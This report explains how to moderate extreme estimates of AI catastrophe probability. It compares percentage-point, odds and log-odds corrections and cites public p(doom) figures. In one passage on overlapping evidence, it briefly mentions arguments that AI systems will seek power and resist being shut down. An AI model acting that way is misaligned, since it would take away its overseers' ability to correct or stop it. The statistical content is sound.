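# Moderating Extreme Probabilities of Catastrophe on the Linear and Log-Odds Scales

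## Probabilities, odds and the size of a correction

Public estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 99%. People at both ends are told that nobody understands the subject well enough to be that sure, and that they should be humbler and move towards the middle. This advice does not specify how far to move, and the size of a move depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a pessimist moves from 99% to 90% and an optimist moves from 0.01% to 1%. The pessimist has moved much further in percentage points, 9 against roughly 1, but the optimist has moved further in odds, which changed 101-fold for the optimist and 11-fold for the pessimist.

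*How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, a 2023 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, opens with a fairly pure version of the advice to moderate extreme probabilities. The person who started it observed that AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has neither a settled theory nor much hard data, and asked how anyone could then be "very very very sure" of doom or of safety. Later in the discussion, the same person accepted figures from 10% to 90%, but nothing more extreme. One respondent put doom at 90% or more and kept the remaining 10% or so for humility, while granting that this might as easily be too much humility as too little.

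That respondent also doubted that ignorance should lead to a probability near the middle. The respondent argued, in a version they admitted was oversimplified, that most possible arrangements of the solar system's atoms are worthless to humans, so someone who knew nothing about the future would have to expect a bad one. Another participant objected that counting bad outcomes shows little until we know how probable each one is. They disagreed about the anchor, which is the probability a humble person should move towards. The size of the move is a separate question, and we can use even odds as the anchor to examine it.

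### Credence, odds, log-odds and calibration

A *credence* is a person's own probability for a claim, between 0 and 1. *Odds* express the same opinion as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Alan Turing wrote this as p/(1 − p) in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a Second World War codebreaking paper that editors typeset decades later. He linked it to the bettor's phrase "5:2 on", which means odds of 5/2, or a probability of 5/7 (about 71%). A credence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, 99% is 99 to 1, and 0.01% is 1 to 9,999.

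*Log-odds*, also called the logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They equal zero at 50% and have no limit in either direction. A probability of 90% corresponds to log-odds of +2.20 and 10% to −2.20, while 99% corresponds to +4.60 and 1% to −4.60. The optimist's 0.01% corresponds to −9.21.

Percentages stop at 0 and 100, and near those limits a small difference in percentage points can reflect a large difference in opinion. The LessWrong post *Log-odds (or logits)* notes that a step from 50% to 50.01% is trivial compared with one from 99.98% to 99.99%. Both steps are a hundredth of a percentage point, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.0004, while the second doubles them, from 4,999 to 1 to 9,999 to 1. Someone at 99.98% expects to be wrong twice in ten thousand such claims, compared with once for someone at 99.99%.

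*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about ninety of them. *Overconfidence* means stating probabilities further from 50% than the results warrant. A forecaster whose 99% claims come true 90% of the time is overconfident, and so is one whose 0.01% events happen 1% of the time. The pessimist's and the optimist's moves would correct exactly these two errors.

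Both terms describe a set of claims, though, and there are no past human extinctions to check such claims against. The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague forecasts by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks that for the death of all humans this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". So anyone who calls a 99% credence in catastrophe overconfident is judging the arguments behind it, or extrapolating from how people do on other questions. One participant in the LessWrong discussion made the same point by asking whether the doubter had well-calibrated beliefs in other domains, and had ever tested them.

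### The two moves, measured five ways

The table shows the size of each change but not its direction, except in the row for the ratio of probabilities, which is the new probability divided by the old one. A bit is one doubling or halving of the odds.

| Measure | 99% to 90% | 0.01% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9 | 0.99 |
| Ratio of probabilities | 0.91 | 100 |
| Ratio of odds | 11 | 101 |
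| Natural log-odds | 2.40 | 4.62 |
| Bits | 3.5 | 6.7 |

The ratio of probabilities is the least trustworthy of these measures, because the same move can look large or small depending on which outcome is named. When the pessimist goes from 99% to 90% on catastrophe, the ratio is 0.91, which looks like a small change, but the probability of survival rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%. When the optimist goes from 0.01% to 1% on catastrophe, the ratio is 100, but survival falls from 99.99% to 99%, a ratio of 0.99. Percentage points and odds do not have this defect. The pessimist moves 9 points and changes the odds 11-fold, whether the question is about catastrophe or survival.

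The two serious candidates that remain, percentage points and changes in odds, give very different measures of a concession. If both people concede 9 percentage points, the optimist moves from 0.01% to 9.01%, a 990-fold rise in the odds. If both concede 0.99 points, the pessimist moves from 99% to 98.01%, which only about halves the odds. If both instead change their odds 11-fold, the optimist moves only to 0.11%. If both change them 101-fold, the pessimist drops to 49.5%, giving up the original view altogether. Any formula for moderating probabilities has to use one scale or the other, and therefore one of these definitions of an equal concession.

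A large move can still end at an extreme opinion. After moving to 1%, the optimist is exactly as far from even odds, in log-odds, as the pessimist was when starting at 99%.

### Log-odds as a measure of evidence

The case for taking log-odds seriously comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the form Turing called the factor principle, it reads:

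odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Turing illustrated this with invented statistics about heart failure. One man in five dies of it, so the odds that a man will die of it start at 1 to 4. Two thirds of those men die in their beds, compared with a quarter of other men, so a death in bed multiplies the odds by 8/3. Having a father who died of heart failure multiplies them by 2.4, and having a ground-floor bedroom multiplies them by 10. If the three facts are independent given the cause of death, the combined factor is 64, and odds of 1 to 4 become 16 to 1.

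Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds by likelihood ratios into addition, so a given piece of evidence shifts the log odds by the same amount from any starting point. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, measures this shift in bits, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 always adds one bit. In percentage points, the shift depends on the starting credence. The same evidence raises a credence of 50% by nearly 17 points, to 66.7%, and a credence of 0.01% by about a hundredth of a point, to 0.02%.

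A commenter under *Log-odds (or logits)* worked through a medical case that starts at the optimist's 0.01%. One person in 10,000 has a disease. A test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 3% of healthy people, so each positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 33. One positive result raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.33%, a second to 9.8%, and a third to 78%. If the tests err independently, the three results are equally strong evidence, yet they add about 0.3, 9.5 and 68 percentage points.

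By this measure, going from 0.01% to 1% takes slightly more evidence than going from 10% to 90%, because the first change multiplies the odds by 101 and the second by 81. This seems backwards, since most people would say that someone who goes from 10% to 90% has changed sides, while someone at 1% is still a sceptic. A participant in the humility discussion who made this comparison conceded that it "feels wrong in some important way", and suggested that this is because the probabilities people report are often "vibe checks" rather than the product of any Bayesian calculation.

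The suggestion is a good one, and it limits what log-odds can show. Someone who says 0.01% to mean "no" has not weighed the evidence and arrived at odds of 9,999 to 1 against, and could say 1% tomorrow without having learned anything. The 101-fold factor measures the evidence needed for that move if the starting figure was meant seriously. A measure of evidence also does not automatically suit decisions, because, as another commenter on the log-odds post noted, expected utility uses the probabilities themselves.

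Credit for the measure goes mainly to Turing and I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941. According to *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979), Turing coined the phrase "factor in favour of a hypothesis", worked with the factor's logarithm and was the first to see the value of naming its units. A factor of ten is one *ban*, and a tenth of a ban is a *deciban*, by analogy with the decibel. The name comes from Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets for a secret process called Banburismus. Unknown to Turing, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had written about the logarithm in 1878 under the name "weight of evidence". Good, who titled a survey *Weight of Evidence*, judged the topic almost as important as probability itself.

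Good also thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, is about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive intuitively. One deciban raises a credence of 50% to about 56%. The pessimist's move is 10.4 decibans and the optimist's is 20.0.

### Who holds extreme estimates

Arguments about such numbers reached a wide public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post. The figure alarmed many people, but 10% is as far from even odds as 90% is. A month later, the mathematician Timothy Gowers noted that even 30% within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. He said he was "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular view (Gowers, 2026,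 *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

The clearest case at the high end is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In October, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) reported that he had given a 99.9% chance of human extinction from AI within the next century. VladTV's June interview, *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, has the same figure in its title, also for wiping out humanity. A month before the IBTimes report, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gave his "p(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as 99.99%. Scribner warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control, so the two figures may not refer to the same outcome. If they do,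 they differ by 0.09 of a percentage point but by a factor of ten in odds, which is nearly the factor between 90% and 99%.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), Shendruk lists public figures' estimates, compiled in September, including one above 95% for extinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives no number, but its research scientists predict "an unprecedented catastrophe" in *The Problem* (2024) if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Their forecast is conditional, and an unprecedented catastrophe could fall short of extinction.

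The best-known person at the low end is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs. In an October interview, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Scribner quotes him as calling p(doom), which may be a broader question than extinction, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The campaign group PauseAI lists his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, told readers in September that they need not worry about AI killing everyone by 2030, though he accepts that AI poses many other real risks.

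None of these low-end statements gives a specific number. That hardly matters on the percentage scale, where every candidate is close to zero, but it matters a great deal in odds, because "less likely than an asteroid" could mean 0.1% or 0.0001%, which are a thousandfold apart. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appears in Shendruk's list at ">0%", which rules out no position on the log-odds scale. At the high end, *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* (2026), a fact-check by the news agency Agence Science-Presse, reports figures in circulation from 0.1% to 100%. A credence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so no finite amount of evidence could shift a person who meant it literally.

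Shendruk calls any p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and whose estimate Scribner reports as 10% to 20%, agrees that such estimates are gut feelings. If so, the most extreme figures deserve the least trust. A person may well be able to tell 10% from 50% by feel, but it is much harder to believe that anyone can tell 0.01% from 0.1% that way, even though the two gaps are almost the same size in odds (9-fold and 10-fold).

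## Three formulas for moderating a probability

Someone who accepts that 99% or 0.01% is too extreme can use at least three simple formulas to get a milder figure. A *linear correction* takes a weighted average of the stated probability and the anchor. A *slope correction* multiplies the log-odds by a number below 1. A *shift correction* multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor to move them toward the anchor. Each formula can be set to lower the pessimist's 99% to exactly 90%, but with those same settings, the three formulas raise the optimist's 0.01% to different figures, ranging from 0.11% to 9.2%.

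### The linear correction

new probability = (1 − w) × stated probability + w × anchor

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance to the anchor that the estimate moves. With even odds as the anchor, the pessimist at 99% starts 49 percentage points away. Moving to 90% covers 9 of those points, so w is 9/49, or 0.184. The optimist at 0.01% starts 49.99 points away, and the same weight moves that estimate up 9.18 points, to 9.2%.

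*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) explains that Schanbacher (2014) used this formula to define overconfidence. Under this definition, forecasters are overconfident if averaging all their forecasts with the uniform distribution at some fixed weight would improve their score. The uniform distribution gives every outcome the same probability, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question.

A linear correction towards 50% limits how low or high a result can be. At a weight of 0.184, the anchor contributes 9.18 percentage points to every result, however small the original estimate, so no result can fall below 9.18% or rise above 90.82%. Estimates of one in a million and one in a billion both become 9.2%, close to the optimist's result.

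### The slope correction

new log-odds = s × stated log-odds

Multiplying the log-odds by s is the same as raising the odds to the power s, so a slope of one half takes the square root of the odds. Moving the pessimist from 99% to 90% reduces the log-odds from 4.60 to 2.20, so s is 0.478. The same slope moves the optimist's log-odds from −9.21 to −4.40, which is odds of about 1 to 82, or a probability of 1.2%.

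The slope correction also takes a weighted average of the forecast and the anchor, but in log-odds. The 50% anchor has log-odds of zero, so it drops out of the formula. A slope of 0.478 gives the anchor a weight of 0.522, compared with 0.184 in the linear correction, though both move 99% to 90%. Neyman uses a forecast of 2% to show how much "halfway" to 50% depends on the scale. In percentage points, halfway is 26%, but Neyman argues that anyone who judges forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened should want "much less than 26%". In log-odds, halfway is 12.5%, because odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 7.

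The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) is a practical example of how the same weight has different effects on the two scales. It runs a language model five times on each question and combines the answers, counting a failed run as 50%. If the other four runs return 95%, averaging the probabilities gives 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%. The failed run has a weight of one fifth in both averages. The difference is far larger for low probabilities. If four runs returned 0.01%, one failed run would raise the combined forecast to 10% when averaging probabilities, but only to 0.06% when averaging log-odds.

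A slope correction cannot move a credence of exactly 0% or 100%. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, Han and Budescu (2022) call the formula the Karmarkar equation, after a 1978 paper, and list 0%, 50% and 100% as the three points it leaves unchanged. The linear correction can move both extremes, and lowers a credence of 100% to 90.8%.

### The shift correction

new odds = stated odds ÷ k above the anchor, or stated odds × k below it

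With k = 11, the pessimist's probability moves to 90% and the optimist's, as before, only to 0.11%. The formula moves every probability the same distance in log-odds, whatever its starting value.

Near the middle, a shift can move a credence past the anchor. Dividing the odds by 11, for example, takes a credence of 60% to 12%, which turns a mild leaning into a firm opinion on the other side. A shift used to moderate estimates therefore has to stop at the anchor. The linear and slope corrections don't need this rule because they move a credence only part of the way there.

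### The same correction for both people

Each correction in the table is set to reproduce one person's change in probability and is then applied to the other person's probability. The shift in the last column is not capped at the anchor, so it can move a probability past it.

| Correction | Setting that takes 99% to 90% | Result for 0.01% | Setting that takes 0.01% to 1% | Result for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
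| Linear | weight 0.184 | 9.2% | weight 0.020 | 98.0% |
| Slope | slope 0.478 | 1.2% | slope 0.499 | 90.8% |
| Shift | factor 11 | 0.11% | factor 101 | 49.5% |

The two slopes are nearly equal because, in log-odds, 0.01% is almost exactly twice as far from even odds as 99% is, and 1% is about twice as far as 90%. Each person gives up about half of their initial log-odds, so a slope of exactly one half nearly reproduces both moves, taking 99% to 90.9% and 0.01% to 0.99%.

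The pessimist and the optimist conceded almost the same amount as measured by the slopes, although the pessimist moved further in percentage points and the optimist moved further in odds.

Evidence about one probability is not enough to choose a formula. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, describe an image classifier that gave one indistinct picture a 94% chance of showing a plane. Data on the classifier's past performance indicated that such scores were right only about 80% of the time. If we treat this as a yes-or-no question, a linear weight of 0.318, a slope of 0.504 or a shift by 3.9 would each take 94% to 80%. But they would take 0.01% to 15.9%, 0.96% and 0.04% respectively.

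### Slope and shift in one function

The *linear-in-log-odds function* combines a slope with a shift:

new log-odds = γ × stated log-odds + ln δ

Written in probabilities, it is

new p = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ is the slope, and δ multiplies the odds after the slope is applied. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, apply the function to forecasts of ice hockey results, and note that it leaves probabilities unchanged when γ and δ both equal 1. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the pessimist's odds of 99 to 1 become 9.95 to 1 after the slope is applied and 19.9 to 1 after doubling, so 99% becomes 95.2%. The optimist's 0.01% becomes 2.0%.

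A single value of δ moves every estimate in the same direction, so δ alone cannot moderate both high and low estimates. With γ at 1 and δ at 1/11, the pessimist's estimate falls from 99% to 90%, but the optimist's becomes more extreme, falling from 0.01% to 0.0009%. The shift correction in the table therefore has to use 1/11 for the pessimist and 11 for the optimist, which amounts to two functions with a rule for choosing between them.

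The function's result also depends on which outcome the probability describes. Guthrie and Franck point out that the new probability of the opposite event is 1 minus the original event's new probability, not the function's output for the opposite event. With δ at 1/11, the function lowers a 99% chance of catastrophe to 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of survival. Putting the 1% chance of survival through the same function would lower it to 0.09%, making the pessimist more extreme.

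Machine-learning researchers call the same equation Platt scaling, and medical statisticians call it *logistic recalibration*. The statisticians use the intercept (the ln δ term) to correct risks that are too high or too low overall, and the slope to correct predictions that are too extreme. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) applies logistic recalibration separately to each diagnosis group.

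A single straight line may still fit badly if the errors are mostly on one side. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), the language-model forecasts were too extreme mainly when they favoured "yes". A single line in log-odds could not correct these high forecasts without making the sound low and middle ones worse, so the researchers preferred a piecewise formula that mainly adjusts the high forecasts. The errors of pessimists and optimists about AI could differ in the same way, in which case no single setting would suit both groups.

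### Temperature scaling

Machine learning also has a slope-only version, called *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling multiplies all the scores by one positive number, β, before the conversion. For a yes-or-no question, this is the slope correction with s = β. The temperature is 1/β, so a slope of 0.478 corresponds to a temperature of about 2.1. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician David Cox, who wrote that when the best-fitting β is below 1, "probabilities vary too much". They credit *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) with popularizing the method as a remedy for overconfident neural networks.

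Temperature scaling works on a credence of 99% from any source, even a person who has no raw scores to multiply. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising each stated probability to the power β and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives exactly the same answer as multiplying the raw scores by β, because whatever the conversion from scores to probabilities loses cancels out in the rescaling. This removes what Vennos and colleagues treat as a serious limit of temperature scaling, that it works only where the scores are available.

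Mattei and Loureiro also prove that, among corrections that are linear in the scores, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes which answer is most probable. In a yes-or-no question, it therefore never moves a probability across 50%. The 101-fold shift, by contrast, moved the pessimist below 50%, to 49.5%.

A slope above 1 *extremizes* a forecast, moving it away from the middle. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried a slope of √3 on one model's forecasts. That slope turns 90% into 97.8%. Although extremizing is the usual remedy for hedging, it made these forecasts slightly less accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that a common way of combining several forecasts and extremizing the result is the same as applying the slope formula to their geometric mean.

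The slope correction is easy to undo, because a slope of 2.09 reverses one of 0.478. Reversing a linear correction can produce an impossible probability. For example, removing a weight of 0.184 on even odds from a 5% estimate that never included it gives −5%.

### A floor and a ceiling

A cruder method is to set a floor and a ceiling. With a floor of 1% and a ceiling of 99%, anything below 1% becomes 1%, anything above 99% becomes 99%, and everything in between stays the same. The optimist makes the full 101-fold move, while the pessimist, who is already at the ceiling, does not move. Bringing the pessimist down to 90% requires a ceiling of 90%, and the matching floor of 10% would raise the optimist slightly higher than the linear correction did.

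Murphy's system uses two such pairs of limits. It keeps submitted forecasts between 2% and 98%, and forecasts from runs that end without a submission between 5% and 95%. Although the limits of 2% and 98% are symmetric, they would multiply the optimist's odds by 204 and only halve the pessimist's.

A floor also discards information. A 1% floor changes credences of 0.9%, 0.01% and one in a billion to 1%, and no later calculation can separate them. The linear and slope corrections preserve the order of estimates, and anyone who knows the setting can recover the original figures unless the corrected ones have been rounded too heavily.

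Much lower floors are used to avoid infinite log-odds. Before converting to log-odds, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) raises any probability below one in a million to one in a million and lowers any above 99.9999% to 99.9999%. This doesn't change the optimist's 0.01%. For someone who claims 100%, however, the corrected credence depends on the ceiling. With a slope of 0.478, a ceiling of 99.9999% gives 99.9%, and a ceiling of 99% gives 90%.

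### Correcting the steps or correcting the product

An estimate as low as 0.01% may come from multiplying several probabilities. Suppose the optimist believes that catastrophe requires four independent events, each with a probability of 10%. The probability that all four happen is 0.01%. The optimist can moderate each probability and then multiply, or multiply first and moderate the result.

| Correction | Each step becomes | Product of the corrected steps | Correction of the product |
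|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight 0.184 | 17.3% | 0.09% | 9.2% |
| Slope 0.5 | 25% | 0.39% | 1.0% |

The linear correction gives a result about a hundred times as large when applied to the product of four 10% steps as when applied to each step before multiplying. Correcting a step adds 7.3 percentage points to 10%, which makes it 1.7 times as large, and four such increases raise the product ninefold. Correcting the product instead adds 9.2 percentage points to 0.01%, which makes it 919 times as large.

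With a slope of one half, the order changes the answer only about 2.5-fold. A small probability nearly equals its odds, so the correction is close to taking a square root, and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. The two answers differ because 10% is too large for the approximation to be exact.

The number of steps also matters. If the optimist had reached 0.01% through two steps of 1% each, correcting the steps first would give 0.83% with the slope and 1.0% with the linear correction. The linear correction therefore takes the same 0.01% to 9.2%, 1.0% or 0.09%, depending on whether the optimist presents it as one judgement, two or four. An optimist who wanted to concede less could divide the argument into more steps.

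The shift correction has the opposite effect. Multiplying the odds of each 10% step by 11, but stopping at the anchor, raises each step to 50%, and four such steps multiply to 6.25%. Applying the correction to the product of the original four steps gives only 0.11%.

Pessimists can face the same choice. If survival requires two independent lucky events, each with a probability of 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 99%. Pessimists who apply the linear correction to each event's probability get a 97.0% chance of catastrophe, while those who apply it to the 99% itself get 90%.

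The right order depends on where the mistake is likely to be. An optimist who was too sure about each step should correct the steps. Correcting the steps doesn't fix the error if the optimist overlooked another route to catastrophe or treated linked steps as independent. The two orders also move the conclusion toward different anchors. Moving each of four steps all the way to even odds gives a product of 6.25%, whereas moving the product itself all the way gives 50%.

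### How the anchor changes the gap between scales

Much of the disagreement over 0.01% comes from using an anchor as distant as 50%. The slope correction accepts any other anchor in this form:

new log-odds = s × stated log-odds + (1 − s) × log-odds of the anchor

*Probabilistic Inference*, a study of how people distort probabilities, takes this formula from Zhang and Maloney. With an anchor of 1% and the settings still at 0.184 and 0.478, the optimist at 0.01% is only 0.99 points from the anchor, so the linear correction adds 0.18 points and gives 0.19%. The slope correction gives 0.11%. The linear result is now less than twice the slope result, whereas it was nearly eight times as large with an anchor of 50%. But the pessimist at 99% is now far from the anchor. The linear correction gives 81% and the slope correction gives 45%, so the two results now differ mainly for the pessimist.

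The number of possible outcomes can determine the anchor. At very high temperatures, temperature scaling gives every outcome an equal share, which is 50% for two outcomes and 10% for ten. Han and Budescu use this share as the anchor in their slope formula. One economist in a European Central Bank survey spread an inflation forecast over nine ranges and put a 95% probability on inflation falling in one of the lowest six. With a slope of 0.62, that 95% becomes 74% if the anchor is one ninth and 86% if the anchor is even odds.

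Yuan and colleagues tested one shrinkage rule on both scales, using the average forecast across a cluster of related questions as the anchor. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The rule lowered the score by 0.9% when applied to probabilities and raised it by 2.3% when applied to log-odds. This is weak evidence for the linear scale, because the rule recalculates its strength on each scale, so the trials differed in more than the scale. Each cluster also contained both an event and its opposite, which the rule pulled towards the same figure.

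Murphy's shrinkage formula uses a different anchor for each question. For questions that have a prediction market, the anchor is the market price. For questions drawn from datasets, it is the share of similar past questions that resolved "yes". For example, that share is 1% for the question of whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%. When there is neither a market price nor a past record, Murphy uses 50%.

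## The kind of error each formula repairs

Murphy's system can look up an anchor for each question, but the right formula depends on how the estimate went wrong, which is harder to find out. A linear correction suits an argument that may be wrong as a whole, a slope suits evidence counted twice, and a shift suits a known bias in one direction. Random error in the log-odds acts like a slope near the middle of the scale and like a shift far from it.

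### A flaw in the whole argument

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. No argument can fully allow for the chance that it is itself mistaken, so the reader has to add that chance:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

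In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound, catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

This is the linear correction from the previous section. The weight w is the probability that the argument fails, and the anchor, or *fallback*, is the probability of catastrophe if it does. If the optimist's argument for 0.01% has a 2% chance of failing and the fallback is 50%, the corrected figure is 1.0%. With a fallback of 10%, it is 0.21%. Low estimates therefore have a floor of about 1% in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

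The same 2% chance that the argument fails barely changes the pessimist's estimate of 99%, which falls to 98.0% with a fallback of 50% and to 97.2% with a fallback of 10%. Even if catastrophe were impossible once the argument failed, the estimate would fall only to 97.0%. Lowering it to 90% requires a failure chance of at least 9%. Ord and colleagues note that the method is symmetrical, since doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one. With a 2% failure chance and a 50% fallback, the two figures reported for Roman Yampolskiy, 99.9% and 99.99%, become 98.9% and 99.0%, and the tenfold difference in odds between them nearly disappears.

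Ord and colleagues use retraction rates to estimate how often careful arguments fail. They cite an analysis of biomedical papers that found a retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000 and used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even this is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction.

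They also examine a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists had argued, in about 30 steps, that the risk of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is far higher than the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was still tiny, at below one in a trillion per year.

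That outcome shows the danger of using 50% as the default fallback. If an engineer's proof that a bridge is safe contains a mistake, the bridge is still far more likely to stand than to fall. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what fallback to use for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They calculate that if its safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the fallback would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume a fallback that low without further argument.

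An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and got 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Without being especially harsh, someone might give an argument about AI a 90% chance of resting on an adequate theory, a 90% chance of applying it through an adequate model, and a 99.9% chance of correct arithmetic. That makes an 81% chance that the argument is sound. The other 19% is very close to the weight of 0.184 that takes 99% to 90%.

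The formulas differ most on extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in spoken remarks at Oxford, put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. On the log-odds scale, a slope of one half would raise 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, and a 101-fold shift in the odds would raise it to about 10⁻³⁸. The linear formula, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw and a one-in-1,000 fallback probability of disaster, would raise it to 10⁻⁷, and is the only one of the three that gives substantial weight to the possibility that the physics is wrong.

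Additional arguments lower the floor on the probability of catastrophe, provided they can fail separately. The LHC's safety case had three in sequence: black holes should evaporate; if they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge; and if they could shed it, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. If an optimist about AI has two independent arguments, each with a 2% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. If catastrophe has even odds when the arguments fail, the floor drops from 1% with one argument to 0.02% with two.

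Ord and colleagues apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the report's estimate of one in a billion would rise to about one in ten million.

### Evidence counted twice

A pessimist can reach 99% by starting from even odds and finding two arguments that each favour catastrophe by 10 to 1. Together they give odds of 100 to 1 if they are independent. If they turn out to be the same argument in different words, the odds should be 10 to 1, or 90.9%. This correction takes the square root of the odds, which halves the log-odds, so its slope is one half. Similarly, an optimist who reached odds of 1 to 10,000 through two 100-to-1 arguments against catastrophe, and then found that they were the same argument, should move to 1 to 100, or 0.99%. These corrections are close to the two moves at the start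 of this report, and double counting is the simplest explanation in which both people made the same mistake.

Complete duplication is rare, but partial overlap is common. An argument that AI systems will seek power and an argument that they will resist being shut down both tend to assume that the systems pursue long-term goals, and if that assumption is false, both arguments suffer. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, work out how much to discount overlap in a model of several equally informed experts. Each expert's score gets a weight of

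1 / ((k − 1)ρ + 1)

where k is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between any two. With no correlation, each score counts in full. With two experts and perfect correlation, each counts half.

The same weight works for arguments in log-odds if the arguments resemble equally precise measurements with bell-curve errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the pessimist's two 10-to-1 arguments get a slope of two thirds, which moves 99% to 95.6%. An optimist who reached 0.01% through four 10-to-1 arguments with the same correlation gets a slope of 0.4, which moves the estimate to 2.5%. At the same correlation, someone with more arguments needs a bigger correction, which a single slope for everyone doesn't provide.

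Double counting also determines the anchor for a slope correction. It exaggerates the estimate's distance from the starting odds, so the correction should shrink the estimate towards those odds. Suppose someone starts from a 1% chance of catastrophe and counts one 10-to-1 argument twice. The result is 50.3%, when it should be 9.2%. In log-odds, shrinking 50.3% halfway towards even odds gives 50.1%, while shrinking it halfway towards 1% gives exactly 9.2%. An estimate of 50% can therefore be badly overconfident, in the sense of being too far from the starting odds, and someone who objects only to extreme numbers would not notice.

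### A known bias in one direction

A shift is the right repair when the odds in every estimate are off by the same factor in the same direction. An error in the starting odds can cause this, because Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the strength of the evidence, which leaves the final odds off by the same factor. In Turing's heart-failure example, the evidence multiplied odds of 1 to 4 by 64 and gave 16 to 1. If only one man in ten died of heart failure, the starting odds would be 1 to 9 and the answer 7.1 to 1. Starting from 1 to 4 would then inflate the odds in every other conclusion about heart failure by the same factor of 2.25, however strong the evidence.

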